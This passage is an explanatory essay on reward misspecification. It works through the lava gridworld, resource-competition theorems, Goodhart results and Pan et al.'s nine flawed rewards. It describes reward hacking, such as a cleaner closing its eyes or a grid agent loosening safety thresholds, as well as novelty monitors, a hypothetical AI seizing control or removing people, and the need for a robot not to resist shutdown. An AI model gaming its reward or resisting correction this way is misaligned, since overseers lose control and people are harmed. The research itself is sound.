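# Why unintended consequences appear in features a designed reward never mentions

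## What does it mean for a reward to leave something out?

Reinforcement learning trains a program to act by scoring what it does. A designer writes a rule that turns whatever happens into a number, the reward, and a training procedure searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The procedure has no other information about what the designer wants. Suppose the designer wants a robot to cross a yard quickly without flattening the flower beds, but the reward measures only speed. Training will then produce a fast robot that flattens the flower beds if they are in its way.

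One natural safeguard is a monitor that raises an alarm when the robot meets something unlike its training. Whether it does so in time depends on which properties of the world it measures and which ones the damage tends to affect.

### A robot, a grid and some lava

The example comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), in which an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which she never considered.

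In a simplified version, the robot moves over a grid whose cells are dirt, grass or lava, and one cell holds the target. A state is a full description of the grid at one moment, which gives the robot's position and what covers each cell. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as whether the robot is on grass. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The training environment is the set of grids on which Alice tried out the robot, and the deployment environment is wherever it works afterwards.

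The proxy reward is the one Alice wrote down. The intended reward, which many papers call the true reward, would score every outcome as she wants. Outside experiments, nobody has written down the intended reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take rewards to be linear, as much later work does: every feature has a weight, and the reward of a state is the weighted sum $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the feature values and $w$ the weights. The reward of a route is the sum over the states along it. For the grid, let each step cost 1, let grass cost 2 more, and let the target give 10:

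- proxy reward = 10 × target − 1 × steps − 2 × grass cells + 0 × lava cells
- intended reward = 10 × target − 1 × steps − 2 × grass cells − 100 × lava cells

The training grids had no lava. In the deployment grid the robot has two sensible routes.

| Route | Steps | Lava cells | Proxy total | Intended total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 − 100 = −94 |
| Detour, all on dirt | 8 | 0 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

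A robot that maximises the proxy reward drives into the lava, for a gain of 4 points. Any lava weight below −4 would have made it go around, so Alice only needed to think of lava, not to estimate accurately how bad it is. No amount of testing on the training grids would have revealed the omission, because the two formulas give the same total on a route without lava.

### Four ways to leave a feature out

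A proxy reward omits a feature when the intended reward depends on that feature and the proxy does not. This can happen in at least four ways, which differ in how much information about the feature the robot's software contains.

In the simplest case, the software records the feature and the designer gives it a weight of zero. This is often harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no change of plan that raises the proxy total can lower the owner's. But if the proxy rewards only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, 1 to 0, even though the owner gets 1 from the first plan and 2 from the second. Roughly, an omission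 is safe if the omitted features together don't outweigh any single feature that remains. Omitting lava, at −100 against a target worth 10, fails that test badly. The same structure appears in language models. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) writes the true reward as the training reward plus a missing component, and gives the example of a model whose training reward measures factual correctness and ignores the requested format or style.

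A feature may also have a weight that nothing ever tested, because the feature never varied in training. Alice's software might contain a lava indicator that read zero on every training grid. Whatever weight it carried, −100 or 0 or +50, the robot would have behaved identically, so good behaviour in training is no evidence that the weight is right. (The lava in the grid above is omitted in both ways at once: its weight is zero, and training never tested it.)

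Rewards learned from people have the same weakness. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table, keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the person does not care about the laptop, or perhaps they had too much to attend to. When a demonstrator does not attend to a feature, the demonstrations are equally likely whatever the feature's true weight, so the data cannot show whether the person was indifferent to the feature or neglected it. Merker and colleagues use variance to look for neglected features, reasoning that people hold a feature steady when they attend to it. Their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), sorts features into well-supervised, underspecified and irrelevant ones and has the robot ask about the underspecified ones. Variance is a poor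 guide to a feature like lava, though, because a feature that stays at zero in every demonstration has no variance, whether or not the demonstrator cares about it.

Other features are present in the raw observations but not defined in the software. A robot arm's state might include the position of every joint and object, while its list of features doesn't include "horizontal distance from the laptop". In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) describe any finite feature list as a truncation of an infinite collection, and hold that for most real tasks nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. Learning the reward directly from raw observations avoids the list, but many reward functions will then fit the same demonstrations while assigning different rewards in situations the demonstrations never covered.

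Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a case like this into the simulation they used to test their remedy. Each terrain type produces a distribution of 50-dimensional observations, and the designer fits a reward to samples of dirt, grass and target. The fitted reward still gives a lava cell a score, but the score is arbitrary because it depends on where lava's observations happen to fall. So "the proxy does not depend on lava" has a looser meaning here than a weight of zero. The score may change when lava appears, but the change does not reflect anything about lava that Alice cares about.

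Finally, the sensors may not capture the feature at all. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driving simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. A road with an ambulance and a road without one call for different actions, but they are the same state to an agent trained in this simulator, so no amount of simulated practice will teach it to pull over for the ambulance. The researchers call a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's action there is unacceptable in at least one real situation that maps onto that state.

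The ambulance is close to being an unnamed feature, since a camera on a real car would presumably register it and the loss would happen later, in the agent's description of the scene. A workable test is whether any program, given all the sensor data, could tell the two situations apart. If one could, the feature is merely unnamed. Lidar (a laser sensor that measures shape) cannot detect colour, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out, so no program could recover colour from lidar data alone.

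A system can also have information without knowing that it matters. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) mentions a robot that can observe the scratch it left on a wall but has no indication that anyone minds.

### Side effects and reward hacking

The usual name for what happens to the wall is a side effect: an unwanted result of pursuing a task, in something the proxy reward does not score. The term comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), whose *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. Their robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. Alice's counterpart could add a penalty for the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls,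 and listing every possible breakage may not be feasible. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment, they argue, amounts to indifference about the others, and an agent may then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at the task. (A theorem on incomplete objectives, which Skalse and colleagues summarise, gives conditions under which the loss has no limit.)

Definitions of a side effect vary somewhat. Saisubramanian and colleagues count any undesired effect beyond the intended ones, including cases where the objective was fine but the agent lacked knowledge. For example, self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not move, because the software lacked the information that edging forward startles a bird. Their example of a car that splashes pedestrians because it does not slow for puddles fits the narrower definition better, because the car's objective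 is to minimise travel time and does not include keeping pedestrians dry. The term is also used for language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly raised the question of side effects in these agents when evaluating a finished agent.

Amodei and colleagues contrasted side effects with reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in how it measures success. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Later formal definitions are broader. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. The two rewards in the lava grid meet this definition, because the direct route scores 6 under one reward and −94 under the other, while the alternative scores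 2 under both.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some ordinary "base" policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. This definition lets the two rewards diverge without limit in states the base policy rarely or never reaches, such as lava. If the base policy takes the detour, the proxy and the intended reward agree perfectly along its path, but optimising the proxy lowers the intended total from 2 to −94.

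Both definitions suit their purpose, but they group together two failures that would look quite different to a monitor. When the cleaning robot closes its eyes, it distorts the count of visible messes, which the reward scores, and that count may well look odd. When the robot breaks the vase, every quantity in the reward can look normal. The older, narrower sense of reward hacking distinguishes between these failures.

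### Novelty, and the argument in question

A novelty detector flags states unlike those seen in training. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, group novelty, anomaly and outlier detection under out-of-distribution detection. They distinguish two reasons an input might be unfamiliar. For a car built for European roads, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the conditions the designers planned for, while a rare European sign lies inside them but is scarce in the training data. Out-of-distribution detection is less settled in reinforcement learning, which has no concrete definition of it, according to *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025).

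A serviceable one comes from Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*: a detector learns from a set of normal trajectories and then returns an anomaly score for every time step of a new one. One of the eight detectors they compare computes

$$z_t = (x_t - \mu)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (x_t - \mu),$$

which is the squared distance of the current description $x_t$ from the training average $\mu$, after rescaling each direction by how much it varied in training ($\Sigma$ records that variation, and $\lambda I$ is a small correction for numerical stability). The formula leaves open what goes into $x_t$. Somebody has to choose the representation, the set of numbers by which the system describes a state, and a change that leaves those numbers alone leaves the score alone too.

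One option is to fill $x_t$ with the reward-relevant features, which are those that change the proxy reward. There are few of them, and the designer has already declared them important. Whether such a detector can catch an unintended consequence depends on whether the proxy reward includes the affected feature and whether that feature took similar values in training.

| | Value familiar from training | Value novel |
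|---|---|---|
| **Feature mentioned in the proxy reward** | Crossing a few cells of grass | Crossing a lawn far wider than any in training |
| **Feature omitted from the proxy reward** | Breaking a vase of a kind present throughout training | Driving onto lava |

A detector that monitors only reward-relevant features should flag the wide lawn but may miss the lava, which a detector that also measured terrain might catch. A broken vase is harder to detect. If the robot knocked over vases throughout training without losing reward, even a detector that monitors every feature would not flag a broken vase as novel.

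A side effect by definition falls on something the proxy reward does not score, so it is trivially true that side effects appear in features the reward leaves out. The argument worth testing covers all unwanted consequences of a designed reward, including reward hacking. These consequences appear mostly in features the reward never mentions, and a novelty detector that watches only reward-relevant features will therefore miss most of them.

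## Why would an agent damage what its reward leaves out?

A reward can omit a feature without putting it in danger. A robot that scores points for crossing a yard gets nothing for sparing the greenhouse next door, but it may never go near the greenhouse. So omission alone is not enough reason to expect that optimising a reward will disturb things the reward does not measure. Indifference and competition are two mechanisms that could cause such disturbance.

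### Indifference and competition

An agent is indifferent to a hazard when its reward includes no penalty for entering it, so it enters whenever doing so earns more reward overall. Alice's robot crossed the lava only because that route was shorter. If the target had been in another corner, the same robot might have stayed on dirt throughout, and if two routes had been equally long, its choice between them would have been arbitrary. The damage from indifference therefore depends on how often a hazard happens to lie on the route that earns the most reward.

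When rewarded and omitted features compete for the same limited supply, the agent takes from the omitted ones. Suppose a robot gardener has 100 litres of water a day and a reward that counts only tomatoes. Watering the flowers leaves less water for the tomatoes. As long as more water means more tomatoes, the robot has a reason to keep cutting the flowers' share until they get nothing, even if they aren't in its way.

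The two mechanisms call for different corrections. A modest penalty on lava would have been enough to make Alice's robot prefer the detour, but a small weight on flowers may get them only a little water. The mechanisms overlap somewhat, since avoiding the lava adds four steps and so safety does compete with speed on that one grid. But once the robot has reached the target, it gains nothing by driving over more lava, whereas taking another litre of water from the flowers still grows a few more tomatoes.

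The best-known short statement of the problem does not separate them. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system whose objective depends on only k of the n variables it controls. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of them. Russell was responding on the website Edge to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay that dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a distraction. The word "often" is needed because a variable with no connection to the objective may simply stay where it was. Competition explains why a variable would go to an extreme.

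### A model of competition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the idea into a theorem. They describe the world by L attributes, which are features that a person cares about, each scaled so that more is better. A state is a list of L numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and the model has four parts:

- a utility function $U(s)$, which plays the role of the intended reward and rises whenever any attribute rises
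- a resource constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so that more of anything uses up some of what is available
- a floor $b_i$ for each attribute, below which it cannot go
- a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, with J less than L, and rises with each of those

The robot starts from some state and moves continuously through states that satisfy the constraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the robot's method except that it eventually raises the proxy to its highest value, or keeps raising it forever if there is no highest value.

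By their Theorem 1, if the robot's path converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. If one omitted attribute were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free some of the resource because the constraint rises with every attribute. The robot could then spend that resource on a mentioned attribute. This would raise the proxy, which increases with the mentioned attribute and does not depend on the omitted one. The final state would therefore not have the highest possible proxy score, which contradicts the assumption that the robot optimises completely.

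Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising, and it does not yet show that anything has gone wrong. If the minimum levels are good enough, a person could see every omitted attribute fall to its minimum and still be better off overall.

### Four attributes and a fixed budget

Their own example shows when the person does not end up better off. A company that runs a content recommendation service cares about four things: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is the sum A + B + C + D. The constraint $A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100$ represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the proxy is just A + B.

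Let every floor be zero, and let the service start with a chronological feed at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole budget. If the robot raises A and B equally and lowers C and D equally, it passes through these states:

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

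The revenue gained per unit of diversity lost falls along the way. At the start, giving up a little diversity adds about seven times as much revenue, because squaring means the last units of a large attribute use more resources than the first. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the trade is one for one. By (7, 7, 1, 1) the robot gives up seven units of diversity for each unit of revenue, and it still makes the trade because losing diversity doesn't lower the proxy. The final 0.14-point gain in the proxy lowers utility by 1.86 points.

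A company that checked its results early would have found the proxy and the utility rising together. More than half of the proxy's total gain comes before utility peaks, so good early results are weak evidence about what further optimisation will do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example with every pair of attributes as the proxy, and utility eventually fell below its starting level each time, so the fall isn't due to the particular choice of proxy.

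### When the loss has no limit

The floors at zero stop the damage at 14.14. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which lower floors would let utility fall arbitrarily far. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact. If it holds, then for any u, any proxy over fewer than L attributes, and any omitted attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute means that complete optimisation of the proxy ends with utility at or below u. The converse is also true.

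A set is compact if it is closed and bounded. Here the set is closed because $U$ and $C$ are continuous, so the condition only requires that it be bounded, meaning that all the states that are both possible and reasonably good fit inside a finite box. States far enough away in any direction are either impossible or undesirable.

The condition fails in the first of two small examples and holds in the second. Let $a$ be a mentioned attribute, $b$ an omitted one, and $a + b$ the utility, and start at (0, 0). If the constraint is $a + b \le 0$, the robot can keep trading $b$ for $a$ one for one, raising $a$ without limit while utility stays at 0. The states with utility of at least −1 form an endless strip, which is not compact. If the constraint is instead $e^a + e^b \le 2$, $a$ can never exceed 0.69, however far $b$ falls. The robot ends at a utility of about −9.3 if $b$ has a floor of −10,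 and about −99.3 if the floor is −100. The proxy gain is practically the same with either floor.

The proof that compactness is sufficient resembles that of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that there is a highest proxy score among feasible states with utility at least u. If the omitted attribute's floor is low enough, the robot can exceed that score by lowering the attribute further and using the freed resource to raise a mentioned one. Any state with a score above that maximum must have utility below u. Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if compactness fails, there is a proxy and a path on which the robot optimises completely while utility keeps returning to u or more.

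Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} \Big/ \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i},$$

which is the utility that a person gets from spending one more unit of the resource on it. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as each attribute grows, then, with some technical conditions on $U$ and $C$, the set is compact. In the four-attribute example the sensitivity of an attribute with value x is 1/(2x). (That example fits the model only with floors at zero or above, because a square grows again below zero and the constraint would no longer rise with every attribute.)

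### Competition for effort

The same thing happens when the limited resource is effort. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people whose pay depends on some of their tasks shift effort away from the tasks that are hard to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply their model to AI systems. The quality of a system's work has N dimensions, the evaluation covers K of them, and the system divides a fixed budget of effort among all N, with diminishing returns on each. It behaves as if it gave each dimension the weight

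- $\lambda r_i + (1 - \lambda) w_i$ if the evaluation covers dimension i
- $(1 - \lambda) w_i$ if it does not

where $w_i$ is how much the designer cares about the dimension, $r_i$ is how much the evaluation rewards it, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives behaviour in place of the designer's own priorities. Unevaluated dimensions always have the lowest weight relative to what the designer wants, and Wang and Huang prove that they get too little effort.

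For example, suppose two dimensions matter equally, but the evaluation covers only one. Let $w$ and $r$ equal 1, let $\lambda$ be 0.8, and let quality be the square root of effort. The weights are then 1 and 0.2, and the system puts just under 4% of its effort into the unevaluated dimension, where the designer would have chosen 50%. The system neglects that dimension but does not destroy it, since effort cannot fall below zero.

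Wang and Huang also expect the problem to grow as AI agents get more tools, because tools can interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Unless evaluation resources keep up with that growth, the share of dimensions they cover falls towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without bound, but their proof only establishes the shrinking share, and many of the new dimensions may matter very little. Their objection to a single overall score is also weak. They say one number gives feedback on only one dimension, but the intended reward is also one number, and what matters is which features change it.

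### Where competition ends

All these results assume that attributes compete for shared resources. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the constraint rises with every attribute, so lowering any one of them frees resources for the others. The proof of Theorem 1 fails for an attribute that doesn't meet this condition. If rain waters the flowers, for example, the robot gains nothing by letting them die. But it still has no reason to protect them, so it may drive over the flower bed if the bed lies between it and the tomatoes.

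Some omitted features improve. A gardening robot whose reward counts only tomatoes will probably keep its water tank free of leaks. Wang and Huang allow for this when they discuss correlated dimensions. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, evaluating only accuracy will raise coherence too. They hold that some neglect persists as long as the correlation is imperfect. This is plausible, but a little neglect may not be worth worrying about.

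Floors can also limit the loss enough that utility rises overall. If a regulation in the four-attribute example keeps diversity and well-being at 3 or above, the robot ends at about (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3), with a utility of 18.8, up from 16. With a floor of 1, the company breaks even. The starting point matters just as much. From (1, 1, 1, 1), with floors at zero, the same robot raises utility from 4 to 14.14, because diversity and well-being can each fall by only 1.

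The strength of the result therefore depends on how far an attribute can fall, which varies among real attributes. A feed's diversity cannot fall below zero, but harm to a person or an ecosystem may have no limit that anyone would find acceptable.

### How much optimisation it takes

Theorems 1 and 2 also assume that the robot optimises completely. In the example, a robot that stopped at a proxy score of 10 would have produced the best possible outcome, and one that stopped anywhere below 14 would have left the company better off than before.

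*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy reward can raise the true reward at first and then lower it. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) A policy can be described by how often it visits each state and what it does there. The possible descriptions form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and a policy's total reward is a linear function over it. Inside the solid, training can move the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. This also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than a right angle apart. At a face, the policy can't continue in that direction and has to move along the face instead, which may lower the true reward even as it raises the proxy.

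Whether a modest goal is safer than an unlimited one is less clear. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell's remark on the research site Alignment Forum, starts from an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones 15, and taking over the world $10^{60}$. An AI that maximises the number of widgets benefits from the extreme option, while an AI with a target of 15 apparently does not. But suppose that its reward is $-(v - 15)^2$, where v is the number of widgets, and that random events disturb production. The expected reward is then

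$$-\mathrm{Var}(v) - (\mathbb{E}[v] - 15)^2.$$

Working efficiently takes care of the term on the right. The AI can still reduce the variance by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or removing people who might interfere, so an ordinary target can again lead it to push some variable to an extreme value. But the incentive is much weaker, because if efficient production has a variance of 1, all further control over the world can add at most 1 point of reward.

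The most pessimistic result about strong optimisation comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They study agents with a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, and they compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward would rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values of these two cases.

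They then calculate how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold. Assuming that the value of each outcome is independent of all the others, the minimum is

$$\frac{1}{p} \, d(V^\dagger \,\|\, v).$$

Here $p$ is the greatest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome. $V^\dagger$ is the threshold, $v$ is slightly more than the value of maximising a random reward, and $d$ measures how far apart $V^\dagger$ and $v$ are when treated as probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, a $v$ of 0.01 and a $p$ of one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues have far larger amounts in mind. They estimate that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes, and that millions or billions of outcomes must be specified because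 most will turn out to be unattainable. The conclusion that no practical proxy is safe depends on those estimates, and on how far one can infer the value of one outcome from that of another.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid, with a reward that counts outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. This is competition in the sense used above, with the safety margin as the omitted feature. More hopefully, they also prove that, under a mild condition, for any amount of information, however small, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, does better than acting with no information.

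Other work treats the gap between the proxy and the goal as a random quantity and studies its extremes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether the gap has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are not very rare, can determine whether over-optimising the proxy is merely useless for the goal or harmful to it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. They find that when extreme values of both are rare, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. Even very strong optimisation of a flawed proxy is therefore not always harmful.

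### When the reward mentions everything

Competition for resources can cause damage even when the designer has left nothing out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) keep the attributes and the limited resources but give the agent a proxy that rises with every attribute the person cares about. The proxy can be wrong only about how to trade one attribute for another. They prove that for every state in which no attribute can be raised without lowering another, some such proxy leads the agent there. The worst case for the person is therefore the worst of these states.

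In one of their examples, a restaurant agent cares about the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers. A proxy that rises with both can still lead the agent to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The state (10, 0, 0, 0) in the content example is of this kind, and its utility is only 10. A milder error can also do harm. If the proxy gives diversity and well-being a tenth of their proper weight, the robot settles at about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), where utility is 15.5, below the starting value of 16. The company gains only if the proxy gives them more than a seventh of their proper weight.

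This weakens the argument that unwanted consequences fall mostly on omitted features. The feed's diversity collapses in almost the same way whether its weight in the reward is zero or one tenth, even though the reward mentions diversity in the second case. However, Cross and colleagues show only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

### Two remedies and what they assume

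Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, for which they also assume that $U$ and $C$ are smooth, that $U$ has diminishing returns and that $C$ has rising costs.

One remedy is to let the robot change only the attributes the proxy includes and hold all others fixed. The proxy is the person's own utility function with the other attributes set to their current values. It therefore equals the person's utility in every state the robot can reach, so the robot can't raise the proxy while lowering the utility. But this assumes that a robot can keep constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Practical impact penalties are meant to approximate this remedy by discouraging change in general.

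Holding attributes fixed can also rule out any benefit, even though the guarantee holds. At (1, 1, 7, 7), with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the robot has no budget left to raise A + B above 2.

The other remedy is to let the person watch the robot and change the proxy at regular intervals. This fails if the robot destroys a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, which still improves its proxy. The only safe response to such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which never gives up more of an attribute than its proxy gain requires. They prove in Theorem 3 that if the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, any sufficiently small step that raises the proxy also raises utility.

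At (1, 1, 7, 7), the sensitivities are 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. So A + B is the right proxy at first, though ruinous in the long run. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, the guarantee ends, and the person should stop the robot. To do this, the person must know which attributes currently matter most, including those not in the proxy. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and must not resist being given a new proxy or being switched off.

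Combining the two remedies guarantees the best outcome, which neither does alone. At each step the person puts the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds the rest fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), a proxy of revenue and diversity leads to (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. A proxy of engagement and well-being then leads to (5, 5, 5, 5), with the maximum utility of 20. However, the combination requires the assumptions of both remedies.

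Marklund and colleagues also recommend updating the proxy, and suggest that an agent could ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. Updating works better when the damage comes from competition than when it comes from indifference. The flowers lose water over days, so the gardener's owner can notice and step in. But Alice's robot reaches the lava in a single move, and may be destroyed before she sees what her reward left out.

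## Do observed failures fall on omitted features?

Indifference and competition explain how optimizing a reward can damage the features it omits, but not how often this happens compared with other failures. One could object that this comparison is circular, because side effects are by definition effects on omitted features.

The objection holds for the strict definition of "side effect", but in practice people use the term more loosely. Saisubramanian and colleagues count among side effects a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house. The harm fell on the cleanliness of the floor, which the robot was supposed to improve, presumably because it measured dirt badly. So you can't tell from the label "side effect" which feature was harmed without checking the case itself.

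### Dividing up a loss

When the intended reward is linear, a loss can be divided exactly among the features. Let $R$ be the intended reward, $\pi$ the policy that training on the proxy produced, and $\pi'$ a better policy. Then

$$R(\pi) - R(\pi') = \sum_i w_i \, [\phi_i(\pi) - \phi_i(\pi')],$$

where $\phi_i(\pi)$ is the total of feature $i$ under policy $\pi$ and $w_i$ is its weight in the intended reward. For Alice's robot, the direct route gains 4 points over the detour by saving steps and loses 100 on lava, for a total of −96. The whole loss lies on the omitted feature.

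The failure had to fall on lava, the feature Alice's proxy omitted. She gave the target, the steps and the grass the right weights, and the robot optimised her proxy completely, so no other route could have a higher proxy total. Any route with a higher intended total therefore had to do better on lava. The same reasoning applies whenever omission is the designer's only mistake.

If the designer includes every feature in the reward but gets some weights wrong, any loss occurs in features the reward mentions. The recommendation feed's loss of diversity therefore counts as bad weighting if the proxy gave diversity too little weight and as omission if it gave none, though users would barely notice the difference.

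We need evidence about designers' mistakes to determine how much of the harm from misspecified rewards involves omitted features and how much involves features the designer mentioned but weighted or measured badly. The theorem on incomplete objectives cannot settle this because it assumes an omission.

### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to compare different mistakes in reward design. They used four simulations: road traffic that included some self-driving cars, COVID restrictions in a city, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these simulations, each paired with an intended reward. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and checked whether the intended reward fell as the networks became more capable.

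They sorted the proxies into three types. A proxy with the wrong weights covers the same goals as the intended reward but gives them the wrong relative importance. One with the wrong concept uses a different quantity to measure a goal, and one with the wrong scope measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

| Simulation | Type of error | Flaw in the proxy | Did the intended reward fall? |
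|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes |
| Traffic | Wrong concept | Average velocity in place of commute time | Yes |
| Traffic | Wrong scope | Velocity measured only near a merge | Yes |
| COVID | Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No |
| COVID | Wrong concept | Political cost left out | Yes |
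| Riverraid | Wrong weights | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Wrong concept | Survival with little shooting, in place of game score | No |
| Insulin | Wrong concept | Health risk in place of total cost | Yes |

The intended reward decreased under one of the four proxies with wrong weights, three of the four proxies with the wrong concept, and the only proxy with the wrong scope.

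A proxy reward with the wrong weights omits nothing, since it covers the same features as the true reward. Velocity on unmonitored stretches of road is an omitted feature, because a proxy with the wrong scope gives it no weight. Only some of the proxies that use the wrong concept omit a feature. The COVID proxy is a clear case, because it leaves out political cost. The larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see many signs of infection, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low but incurred that political cost.

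The insulin proxy omits the price of insulin. Larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Even so, treatment by the larger networks cost more overall.

The velocity proxy is harder to classify. Larger networks learned to stop a self-driving car on the on-ramp so that the many cars on the main road never had to slow down for it. This raised average velocity but also lengthened the average commute, because passengers on the ramp were stuck. It seems fair to call commute time an omitted feature, since the proxy doesn't include it, but also fair to say that the designer thought of congestion and measured it badly.

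In Riverraid, the omitted feature improved. The proxy did not count points, but larger networks flew better, survived longer, and collected points by passing checkpoints.

Omissions account for four of the five harmful proxies if every wrong-concept and wrong-scope proxy counts as an omission, and for three if the velocity proxy counts as bad measurement instead. Both are majorities, but of only five cases. If the five harmful outcomes were assigned at random among the nine proxies, at least four would fall on the five wrong-concept and wrong-scope proxies one time in six.

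One of the "No" entries is also doubtful. Pan and colleagues mostly varied the size of the network, but they report that longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement eventually lowered the intended reward. If that counts as harmful, omissions account for four of the six cases, or three on the stricter reading.

A larger problem is that the researchers invented the proxies. Their experiment can suggest which errors are dangerous, but not how often real designers make each one. Even the comparison of dangers depends on how wrong the researchers made the weights, and a weight can be wrong by any amount.

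### Agents that follow instructions

Agents built on language models have no reward formula that investigators can read. Developers train the model with rewards partly learned from people's judgements, and a user then gives it an instruction. The learned reward and the instruction together serve as the proxy. Nobody can list the features a learned reward depends on, so researchers can only check whether the instruction mentioned the thing that was damaged. Showing that the instruction didn't mention it is weaker than showing that the reward omitted it, because an agent may delete a file even if its training penalised such deletions.

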